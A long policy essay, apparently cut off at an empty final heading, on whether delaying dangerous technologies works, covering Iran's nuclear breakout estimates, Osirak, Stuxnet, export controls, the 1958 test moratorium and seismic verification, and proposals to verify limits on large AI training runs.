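Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges. If enriched further, its 20 percent enriched uranium was nearly enough for one bomb, and its low-enriched uranium was enough for half a dozen.

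The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* sets out the new limits. For ten years, Iran could install up to 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges and use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. For 15 years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. It also had to accept closer inspection and rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would produce very little plutonium, the other route to a bomb.

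The 300 kilograms refers to uranium gas, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium. Starting with that much, 5,060 centrifuges would need 9.2 months to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Strategic Simplicity's model also gives about nine months, but adding time for Iran to rearrange its centrifuges brings the total closer to a year. The Obama administration estimated about 12 months, and the American intelligence chief gave a similar figure in January 2019.

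Iran had to accept both limits for this to work. If it had cut only the number of centrifuges and kept its large stock of low-enriched uranium, it could have broken out in about four months or less. If it had cut only the stock and run all of its roughly 18,000 installed IR-1 centrifuges, it would have needed about two and a half months.

### From a year to a week

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step. By June 2020 it had over 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and several hundred more advanced centrifuges, and the Arms Control Association put its breakout time at three to six months. Iran had told the IAEA about the breaches in advance and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief.

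In *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security*, Beasley and Mehvar (2024) describe breakout time as a measure that negotiators created to link Iran's nuclear work to sanctions. Each side could then put pressure on the other by changing its part of the arrangement. When Washington restored sanctions, Iran could respond by enriching faster without rushing to build a bomb.

President Biden wanted to restore the deal, but Iran's parliament had ordered further enrichment. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. President Raisi, who took office later that year, slowed the talks.

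| Date | Estimated breakout time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2–3 months | Stocks up to 20%, over 10,000 machines |
| 2016 to early 2019 | About 12 months | Limits of the deal |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Larger stock, some advanced machines |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks | Stock at 60%, many advanced machines |
| May 2025 | Probably under a week | Larger stock at 60% |

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave the 2024 estimate, and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the 2025 one. In May 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. By the formula, this stockpile is consistent with a breakout time of under a week. Strategic Simplicity puts the output of each of Iran's newer IR-6 centrifuges at about six SWU a year. At that rate, ten cascades, or 1,700 centrifuges, could turn 38 kilograms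 of 60 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in four days.

A week is too short for governments to detect a breakout, agree on a response and carry it out, but they had enough time in the years before Iran's breakout time fell that low. Iran's steps were mostly public and gradual, and other countries answered with sanctions and talks that failed to restore the limits. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 had called for signals that were clear, simple and vivid, such as a forbidden mine. Iran's breaches were clear, but each was small, and none forced other governments to decide whether to act. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

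### What the measure leaves out

Breakout time ends when a country has the material for a bomb. It would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the explosives and, for a missile, make the weapon small enough to fit on it. Crisis Group estimated in *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) that these steps would take Iran another 6 to 18 months. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 put the whole process at about two years, compared with six months for the material alone.

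This suggests that governments have more time than the estimate implies. But the later steps need much less space and equipment than enrichment and are easier to hide, so the extra months may not help other governments if they lose track of the uranium once Iran has made it. It is therefore reasonable to treat the period when Iran is producing the uranium as the last good opportunity to act, as long as nobody confuses having the uranium with having a finished bomb.

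A single bomb would also be of little use to Iran. An early 2015 article from FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, argued that Iran would need enough material for at least two bombs, one to test and one to keep, and probably three in case a test failed. Making enough for three would take 5,060 centrifuges almost three years starting from natural uranium, but only 25 days starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent. Needing several bombs therefore gives other countries much more warning if Iran's stock of enriched uranium is small, but hardly any extra if the stock is large and highly enriched.

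A more serious objection is that Iran might build a bomb without using its declared plants. American intelligence agencies have long thought that it would be more likely to use a secret site, a route that analysts call "sneak-out". Iran built both its enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, in secret and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies exposed them. The one-year estimate does not cover a plant that inspectors don't know about. Better centrifuges also make a secret plant easier to hide, because a smaller building can hold the same capacity.

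The inspections in the Iran nuclear deal were meant to detect secret plants, and the limits on declared plants made this easier. Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, complained that Iran could keep about 14,000 spare centrifuges in storage. A Brookings commentary replied that destroying them would have been worse, because Iran would then have needed a factory to replace worn-out machines, and legal purchases for that factory would have made purchases for a secret plant harder to notice.

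Others object that breakout time reflects a country's equipment but not its intentions. Crisis Group pointed out that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years before 2015, yet Iran had not tried to build a bomb. In its view, leaders who thought their survival depended on a bomb would accept even harsher sanctions to get one. The pattern held in 2024 and early 2025, when breakout times were short and Iran still had not made weapons-grade material for a bomb. But Iran might have acted differently if it had felt more threatened, and governments plan for that possibility because they can't know what its leaders intend.

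### Is a year better than six months?

Crisis Group and FPRI disagreed about the deal, but both doubted that a longer breakout time would help much. Crisis Group argued that American forces in the Persian Gulf could attack within days, so there was little practical difference between breakout times of 6, 12 and 24 months. The FPRI article made a similar point and added that Iran's leaders were unlikely to change their minds halfway through a dash for the bomb. It suggested that the certainty of a quick attack might deter them better than a long period of bargaining.

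Both arguments depend on air strikes being an acceptable and effective response. David Albright, a nuclear analyst quoted in the FPRI article, noted that with a short breakout time an attack would be the only option. An extra six months adds little to an air force's chances of success, but it gives governments time to confirm ambiguous evidence, win over allies and try other measures before bombing. Even if sanctions worked only one time in five, they would be worth trying before a war, as long as air strikes could still follow in time.

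Strikes may also fail. According to the FPRI article, Fordow is deep enough underground to survive many attacks, so a dash there would be harder to stop even if it took longer. The final deal ended enrichment at Fordow for 15 years but left the site in place. At such a plant, useful warning lasts only until the machines are back underground and running, which may be much shorter than the breakout time.

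### Estimates that depend on assumptions

Experts who use the same inspection reports reach different breakout times because they make different assumptions about how well the centrifuges work, how many would break, how much uranium Iran would waste and how quickly it could install more machines. Kuperman argued that Iran might need less than 25 kilograms for a bomb. If 20 kilograms were enough, the breakout time would fall from 11.4 months to 9.1. The Brookings commentary argued that Iran would probably not risk using so little in its first bomb.

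The two sides also disagreed about the spare centrifuges. Iran had installed just over 5,000 machines in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 the following year, so the Brookings commentary argued that it could not quickly bring 14,000 back into use without inspectors noticing. The FPRI article, written a few months earlier, was less confident, noting that North Korea had reversed similar disabling measures faster than expected and that Albright's institute had found no disabling method that would take more than six months to undo.

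A subtler weakness is that Iran could shorten its breakout time without openly breaking out. To stay under the limit on its stock, it had to keep getting rid of the uranium it enriched. The FPRI article suggested that Iran might stop doing so and blame a technical fault, a tactic it called "creepout". At one SWU per machine, the 5,060 IR-1s produce about 90 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium a month. After five months Iran would have 665 kilograms, and its breakout time would have fallen from 9.2 months to about four. It is politically difficult for governments to respond to a reported fault at a conversion plant as seriously as to an open breakout, but they would have to.

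Given these uncertainties, an estimate of "about a year" is better for comparing two sets of limits than for planning a response, because most errors affect both sides of the comparison. Whatever the true output of each centrifuge, Iran would have needed several times longer to produce a bomb's worth of uranium in 2016 than in 2013.

### Knowledge that the limits could not remove

The Arms Control Association accepts that restrictions can lengthen the work but cannot erase what Iranian engineers know. Those engineers also learned more after 2018. Strategic Simplicity compares the original deal with one that imposed the same limits on Iran today. Iran now has far better machines and has shown that it can install about six cascades a month instead of two, so its breakout time under those limits would be four or five months instead of about a year.

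A stricter deal would do only slightly better. If Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, its breakout time in the same model would be six or seven months. This assumes that it has enough machines ready or could make them quickly, which may no longer be true because of damage to its factories. But the comparison suggests that after an agreement to delay breaks down, restoring its terms may not produce the same delay, because the other side has learned in the meantime.

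The limits were also temporary. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off with the Iran deal*, a defence of the agreement, acknowledged that Iran could start installing advanced centrifuges after 2025 and that its breakout time would probably shrink after 2030, when the limit on its stock ended. Critics asked what the deal was for if Iran could legally return to a short breakout time.

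### A decade as the aim

Defenders replied that nobody had a way of stopping Iran permanently. American intelligence agencies had judged since 2007 that Iran could build a bomb if it chose to, and the Arms Control Association describes the realistic goal as making a breakout harder and less attractive, not impossible. Bombing the plants would also only delay the programme, and might persuade Iran's leaders that they needed a bomb. On this view, critics who objected that the deal merely delayed Iran had to show that some alternative would delay it longer or make better use of the time.

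They also questioned whether Iran would eventually build a bomb at all. The Brookings commentary on breakout timelines rejected the "air of predestination" in much of the debate. In 2012 James Clapper, then the head of American intelligence, testified that Iran weighed costs and benefits and that other countries could therefore influence it. If so, Iran's leaders might no longer want a bomb after ten years in which making one would have been slow and easy to detect. The expiry of the limits would make the deal a failure only if nothing else changed in the meantime.

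This is a good argument for delay if people use the extra time. The Arms Control Association wanted the limits to be accompanied by talks on regional security and investment in Iran's economy, so that Iran would have less reason to want a bomb when the limits ended. Governments made little progress on either. For roughly three and a half years of the planned decade, from January 2016 until mid-2019, Iran stayed about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. Much of the lost time was due to the American withdrawal, which many critics of the deal had supported. But the deal's defenders had also designed a delay that depended on the next American president wanting to keep it.

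## Delay by sabotage, air strike and denial of supplies

Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. If a government refuses such limits, other states may bomb its reactor, break its centrifuges or stop its suppliers from selling to it. These measures delay the programme only until the government repairs the damage or finds another route, and its leaders may work harder on a bomb than before.

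### Osirak

In the 1970s France sold Iraq a research reactor, which the French called Osirak. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections. Uranium reactors produce some plutonium, and Israel believed that Iraq would use it for bombs. In 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core while it was still in France, but the French still delivered the reactor. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed it before it had started to operate. Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least a decade, and in 2002 the former prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years.

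These figures assume that Osirak would otherwise have produced a bomb fairly soon. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, gives reasons to doubt this. A bomb needs at least five kilograms of plutonium. Iraq expected the reactor to make about two kilograms a year, and the CIA expected about one. To divert enough for one weapon, the staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians present every day. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

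*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, to examine what happened after the raid. It describes Iraq's earlier pursuit of a bomb as "both directionless and disorganized". After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

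Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, uranium enrichment. The first claim may be slightly too strong. Saddam had publicly called the French purchase a first step towards an Arab bomb in 1975, and one former Iraqi scientist says Saddam ordered a weapon in 1979, although others who knew the programme question the scientist's honesty. It is safer to say that the raid turned a wavering effort into a determined one. According to The Independent (2021), the State Department called the setback temporary in a classified assessment of August 1981, within ten weeks of the raid, and warned that the attack might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb.

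The best argument for the raid, which Reiter credits to Jeremy Tamsett, is that enrichment proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq's engineers still had several weapon design problems to solve, which would have delayed a plutonium bomb too. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, and Jafar expected enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Then Saddam invaded Kuwait, and after the war inspectors discovered the programme and dismantled it. If the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by a few years, the delay proved valuable because of a war that nobody in Israel could have foreseen in 1981.

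### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, was meant to gain time without an air raid. In 2012 the New York Times reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, compared such claims with the data that IAEA inspectors collected at Natanz. She found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, says that Stuxnet put nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges out of use. If all 9,000 had been running and Iran had taken a year to replace the broken ones, the plant would have lost a ninth of a year's work, or about six weeks.

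The stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so these figures don't prove that the worm had no effect. A report quoted by Dawn concluded that the worm delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of uranium.

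Barzashka argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran, because Iran became more careful about protecting its plants while other countries believed the program had suffered a major setback and paid less attention. She accepts that a cyber-attack could have been very useful if Iran had already been making weapons-grade uranium, which it was not doing in 2009, since a delay of even a few weeks might then have given governments time to stop it by other means.

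*The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argues instead that the worm held up enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 deal. The deal came five years after the damage, by which time Iran had ten times as much low-enriched uranium as in 2008, so a delay of weeks or months can have done little to bring it about. The worm may still have helped by reducing the pressure for an air strike during the talks, but the centrifuge data can't show whether it did.

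### Export controls

Governments also try to slow weapons programmes by refusing to sell the equipment. These refusals worked better when few countries could make the equipment themselves. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and declassified American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls cover.

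The centrifuge design has stayed the same while ordinary factories have improved. Kemp said in an interview with MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. Controls that would have delayed a country by many years in 1960 might therefore delay it very little today. Centrifuge plants are also hard to detect, and a state that makes its own parts leaves fewer purchases for intelligence agencies to trace.

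Kemp thinks the remaining obstacle is the ability to run a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have lacked. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, similarly thinks that dictators in weak states lack the institutions to manage such a project even with foreign help, while a strong state like Iran is much more likely to succeed. Export controls can make a badly run programme worse, because its managers waste time on smuggling and unsuitable parts. The controls therefore mainly delay the states that were already least likely to succeed.

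The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that successful weapons programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those begun later about 17. This seems to count against Kemp, because programmes should have become faster if the technology became easier to obtain. Hymans blames poor management, which fits Kemp's account, but the NPT and export controls also date from around 1970. The later group contains only three programmes, so nobody can separate these causes with much confidence. A state may also be able to make one centrifuge without help but need years to make several thousand reliable ones.

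### Iran since June 2025

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said that they had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at only a few months, and in July a Pentagon spokesman put it at up to two years.

The lower and higher figures can both be right, because Iran might need years to rebuild its plants on the old scale but much less time to enrich the uranium it already had. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. If Iran can still use that stock, about 170 of its newer centrifuges in one hidden building could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about 40 days.

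EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot establish the present size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile. The Insider notes that under the agency's rules, inspectors should verify such material every month.

On 28 February 2026, during negotiations, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The Arms Control Association judged in *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) that these attacks did not fundamentally change the state of the nuclear programme. In June the two sides agreed on a memorandum meant to halt the fighting and allow 60 days for nuclear negotiations. By November they had not reached a nuclear agreement. According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear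 Standoff*, Iran refuses to discuss the programme until the war has formally ended and the United States has accepted its terms on the naval blockade, reparations and frozen assets.

Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In its November report, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material (summarised in JNS, *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. He also told state media that Iran had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats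 (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

The attacks have also strengthened the Iranians who want a bomb. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the Supreme Leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the NPT and to revise the country's defence doctrine. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) points out that this demand had previously come mainly from parliament. Iran remains in the treaty for now and says it does not want nuclear weapons.

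If the 2025 strikes set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months, that delay ended long ago. If they set it back two years, the delay lasts until the middle of 2027. Without inspectors, other governments have to guess which is true.

### More technical time, less warning

An attack can make a bomb take longer to build and still leave other governments less warning. Suppose a state could make enough material for a bomb in six months at plants that inspectors visit, and that the inspectors would notice after one month. Other governments would then have five months to act. Now suppose they bomb the plants, and the state expels the inspectors and needs 18 months to rebuild in secret and make the material. If foreign spies find the new plant after 16 months, other governments have only two months to act, three fewer than before, even though the attack delayed the bomb by a year.

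Governments that want to delay a secret programme may get no warning of it. If spies have a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, there is a 40 percent chance that they find nothing in 18 months. Something like this happened in Iraq, where the scale of the nuclear programme shocked inspectors after the 1991 war. In 2026 the American government offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, some of which inspectors used to collect routinely.

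*For Iran's nuclear program, a month is longer than it sounds* (Malsin and Norman, 2025) argues the opposite. A government that starts to build a bomb is betting that it can finish before anyone intervenes. If the work takes three months longer, others have three more months in which they might discover it and strike again, and this could persuade the government's leaders not to start. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how likely discovery is. If the strike has made discovery less likely, leaders may find a longer secret effort less risky than a short one under inspection.

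Stuxnet did less damage to inspections than the bombs did. Iran let the inspectors stay, so Barzashka had figures to analyse. Sabotage that gains a few weeks and leaves inspectors in place may be better than an air strike that gains a year and drives them out.

A state's response to an attack also depends on how advanced its nuclear program is. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with only a few facilities may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, especially if it cannot find another supplier. A country that has mastered enrichment can rebuild faster and has more people with an interest in doing so. She named Iran as a country where an attack could speed up work on a bomb. Syria was closer to the first case. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and as far as anyone knows Syria had not replaced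 it when rebels overthrew President Assad in 2024.

### When the motive changes first

The delay to Syria's programme outlasted its government. This is the best outcome of delay, and its likelihood depends on how often governments give up. Suppose a state needs five years to build a bomb, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that a new government, an alliance or a peace settlement ends the programme. The chance that it ends before the bomb is built is 23 percent. If other countries could double the work to ten years without changing anything else, the chance would rise to 40 percent. But if the attack that doubled the work also made leaders half as likely to give up in any year, the chance would be 22 percent, and the attack would have delayed the bomb without making it less likely.

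Several programmes have ended this way. South Korea began to look for a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some 20,000 troops, and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civil reactors and to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the order in 1976. Some work continued until President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979. His successor, Chun Doo-hwan, wanted American backing and ended the remaining work.

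Taiwan started its nuclear weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In the 1970s it promised to stop because of American pressure, but it quietly resumed and stopped for good only in 1988, when a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States with evidence. As in South Korea, denial of supplies delayed the program, but the alliance with the United States made the government give it up. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions works mainly on states that depend on the United States, and Iran and Saddam Hussein's Iraq had much less to lose from such sanctions.

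Argentina and Brazil had no protector whose wishes they had to consider. Their military governments feared each other and developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection. American restrictions on nuclear exports in the late 1970s gave them another reason to make their own fuel, so the restrictions may have sped up the development they were meant to prevent. Civilians replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new presidents visited each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes. Both kept the ability to enrich uranium but no longer had a reason to use it for weapons. Historians disagree about whether Argentina had ever decided to build a bomb.

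Comparative studies suggest that nuclear weapons programmes often end without a bomb. Philipp Bleek's 2017 survey counts 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that started a programme to build them and 10 that succeeded. By Hymans's count, all seven programmes begun before 1970 succeeded, compared with three of the ten begun later. Kemp observes that most of the countries that developed centrifuges stopped short of a bomb. These counts show that a weapons programme is a poor example of something that will certainly be finished. They do not prove that delay caused the failures, since the countries that moved slowly may have wanted a bomb less from the start.

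A country's reason for wanting a bomb can also return. In recent surveys about 70 percent of South Koreans have favoured getting their own nuclear weapons, largely because they fear North Korea's and are less sure of American protection. South Korea has large reactors and a skilled industry, and could now build a bomb much faster than it could have in 1976.

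## Time to make limits verifiable

Sabotage and export controls delay a rival without its consent. Governments can also agree to delay the technology together, but each may refuse if it cannot check that the others are complying.

A rough condition shows how good the checks have to be. Let G be what a government gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if others catch it, and d the chance that they do. Cheating pays on average if (1 − d) × G is larger than d × L, so the checks deter it only if

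d > G / (G + L)

If a violator would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 percent to deter it. If the gain is four times the loss, the chance has to exceed 80 percent. Raising the chance of detection that far can take decades, as it did for nuclear tests.

### The moratorium of 1958

By 1958 radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, agreed that scientists should assess whether a test ban could be verified before diplomats tried to write one. The scientists met in Geneva that July and August as the Conference of Experts, with delegates from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War.

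Explosions in the air or under water were easier to detect, because they spread debris or sound over great distances. An underground explosion mainly shakes the ground, as a small earthquake does. The experts proposed about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships. They thought this network could detect underground explosions of about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But they also thought that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be impossible to tell from explosions of that size or larger, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

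The three powers stopped testing in November 1958 and began to negotiate a treaty. They had not built any of the control posts, and the scientific basis for the network soon weakened. The experts had relied on a single small underground test in Nevada. American tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than they had expected, so more earthquakes would resemble a bomb of any given size. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a cheater could make an explosion's signal up to 300 times weaker by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Soviet scientists suspected the Americans of inventing difficulties.

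The moratorium also held back research that a treaty needed. American seismologists wanted to record underground nuclear explosions of known size, but the moratorium ruled these out, so they used chemical explosives instead. They did not measure a nuclear explosion muffled by an underground cavity until 1966, when the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70.

In 1960 the two sides came close to a treaty that would have left out small underground tests. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where leaders might have settled the remaining differences collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after preparing in secret, and carried out nearly 60 tests in just over two months. One, at about 50 megatons, was the largest human-made explosion ever.

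### What the pause gained and what its end cost

For 34 months only France tested, four times. Whether the pause reduced the total number of tests depends on how many there would have been without it. The three powers carried out 55 tests in 1957, and at that pace they would have carried out about 155 during the pause. In the 16 months after it ended, the world's nuclear powers carried out about 250, roughly 175 more than the 1957 pace would have produced, so the extra tests more than made up for those skipped during the pause. If the baseline is instead the 1958 pace of 116 a year, the extra tests made up for only about a quarter of those skipped. That baseline is probably too high, because all three governments hurried to finish tests before they stopped.

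The fallout was worse than these counts suggest, because more than half of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests came in 1961 and 1962. The broken pause also made American leaders less willing to try another. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

The pause gave negotiators time to draft much of a treaty, and the difficulties they met led the American government to fund seismology on a large scale. Monitoring posts would not have prevented the pause from collapsing, because they would have recorded the first Soviet explosion, which other countries detected anyway, but not the months of preparation before it.

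### Inspections or better seismology

By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three. Suppose seismographs recorded 60 suspicious events in a year, four of them secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, they would have had about a 40% chance of finding at least one test with seven inspections and a 19% chance with three.

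| Inspections a year | 60 suspicious events | 20 suspicious events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 51% |
| 7 | 40% | 85% |

If the Soviet Union had accepted all seven inspections, the chance would have risen from 19 to 40 percent. If seismologists had learned to rule out 40 of the 56 earthquakes, it would have risen to 51 percent with no concession from either side. Time spent on research could therefore replace some of the access that the Soviet Union refused.

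By 1963, seismologists could not yet reliably detect underground tests from a distance, so governments banned only the tests they could already detect without entering anyone's territory. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which aircraft, sound detectors and satellites could detect. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the two superpowers continued to develop weapons and carried out well over 1,000 tests underground.

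### From a partial ban to a full one

The American research programme, Vela Uniform, paid for about 120 standard seismograph stations around the world. Seismologists learned from their records that an earthquake usually produces much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion that sends equally strong waves through the interior. Many earthquakes also start deeper than anyone can drill.

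Officials could still misread instrument data. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They had estimated the size of Soviet explosions with a formula that suited the rock in Nevada. Seismic waves lose less strength under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so explosions there looked larger than they were. In 1988 each side let the other measure one of its tests on site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

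The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, 38 years after the Conference of Experts. Its monitoring system has about 300 working stations, which detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. It recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the first, in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton.

Verification explains only part of the delay. Without good seismology a full test ban would have been much harder to defend, but the seismology was good enough more than a decade before countries agreed to a ban. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in 1982 that networks could already monitor one reliably, but the American government wanted to keep testing. Agreement came only after the Cold War had ended, and the treaty is still not in force because the United States and several other countries whose ratification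 it requires have not ratified it.

### A request to prepare before the need arises

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of making their successors. According to the letter, the world now "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

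Developing the tools before making the decision reverses the order of 1958. This order is easier to support, because people who disagree about whether AI should slow down can agree that governments should be able to slow it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but, as the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes, it left the pacing mechanisms undefined. Engineers cannot design a measuring instrument until somebody decides what to measure.

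### What inspectors would have to see

The most detailed answer comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Many existing models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

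The treaty would track chips because nobody can see a training run from outside. It would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10^24, but only a week to reach 10^22. The limit on chips makes a forbidden run very slow but does little to enforce the lower threshold. Someone who hid about 390 chips, worth about $12 million, could complete a forbidden run in a month. A government looking for violations would have to find fairly small groups of chips as well as giant data centres.

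| What to observe | Evidence available now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use, informants | A complete count, including smuggled chips |
| Large training runs | Company records, inspectors on site | Tamper-resistant meters that rival governments trust |
| How computing power is divided | Company records | A way to confirm them without revealing secrets |
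| New training methods | Informants, interviews | Any instrument that could detect them |

Checking how a company divides its computing power is harder than checking how much it has. A rule might require the company to spend a certain share on safety research, as in Gan's scenarios, but the same chips serve customers, train models and run safety experiments. Chips usually exchange far more data when training a large model than when answering customers' questions, so the traffic between them is a useful clue to what they are doing. The clue is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its training producing answers. Even perfect measurement of how the chips are used could not settle whether an experiment counts as safety research.

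In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI. They include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. With several methods in place, a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices, and a rival government would try to break them.

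New training methods may be the hardest to control, because an idea for a better method needs no special building or equipment. If researchers cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the 10^24-operation limit after about 15 months. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some research too.

### Verification that gets harder with time

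Seismologists in 1996 were looking for the same kind of vibration as in 1958, so nearly every year of research helped them. AI verification may not improve so steadily. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread, more manufacturers will make them and AI will speed up its own development, any of which would make monitoring harder. A delay helps verification only if monitoring tools improve faster than AI development becomes easier to hide.

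Chip policy affects how easily a treaty could be verified. Few companies can make advanced AI chips at present, which makes new ones easier to trace. On 16 November 2026 the American government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China is also building its own chip industry, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China succeeds, American officials will be able to see much less of the supply chain that a treaty would have to track.

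### Access that states may refuse

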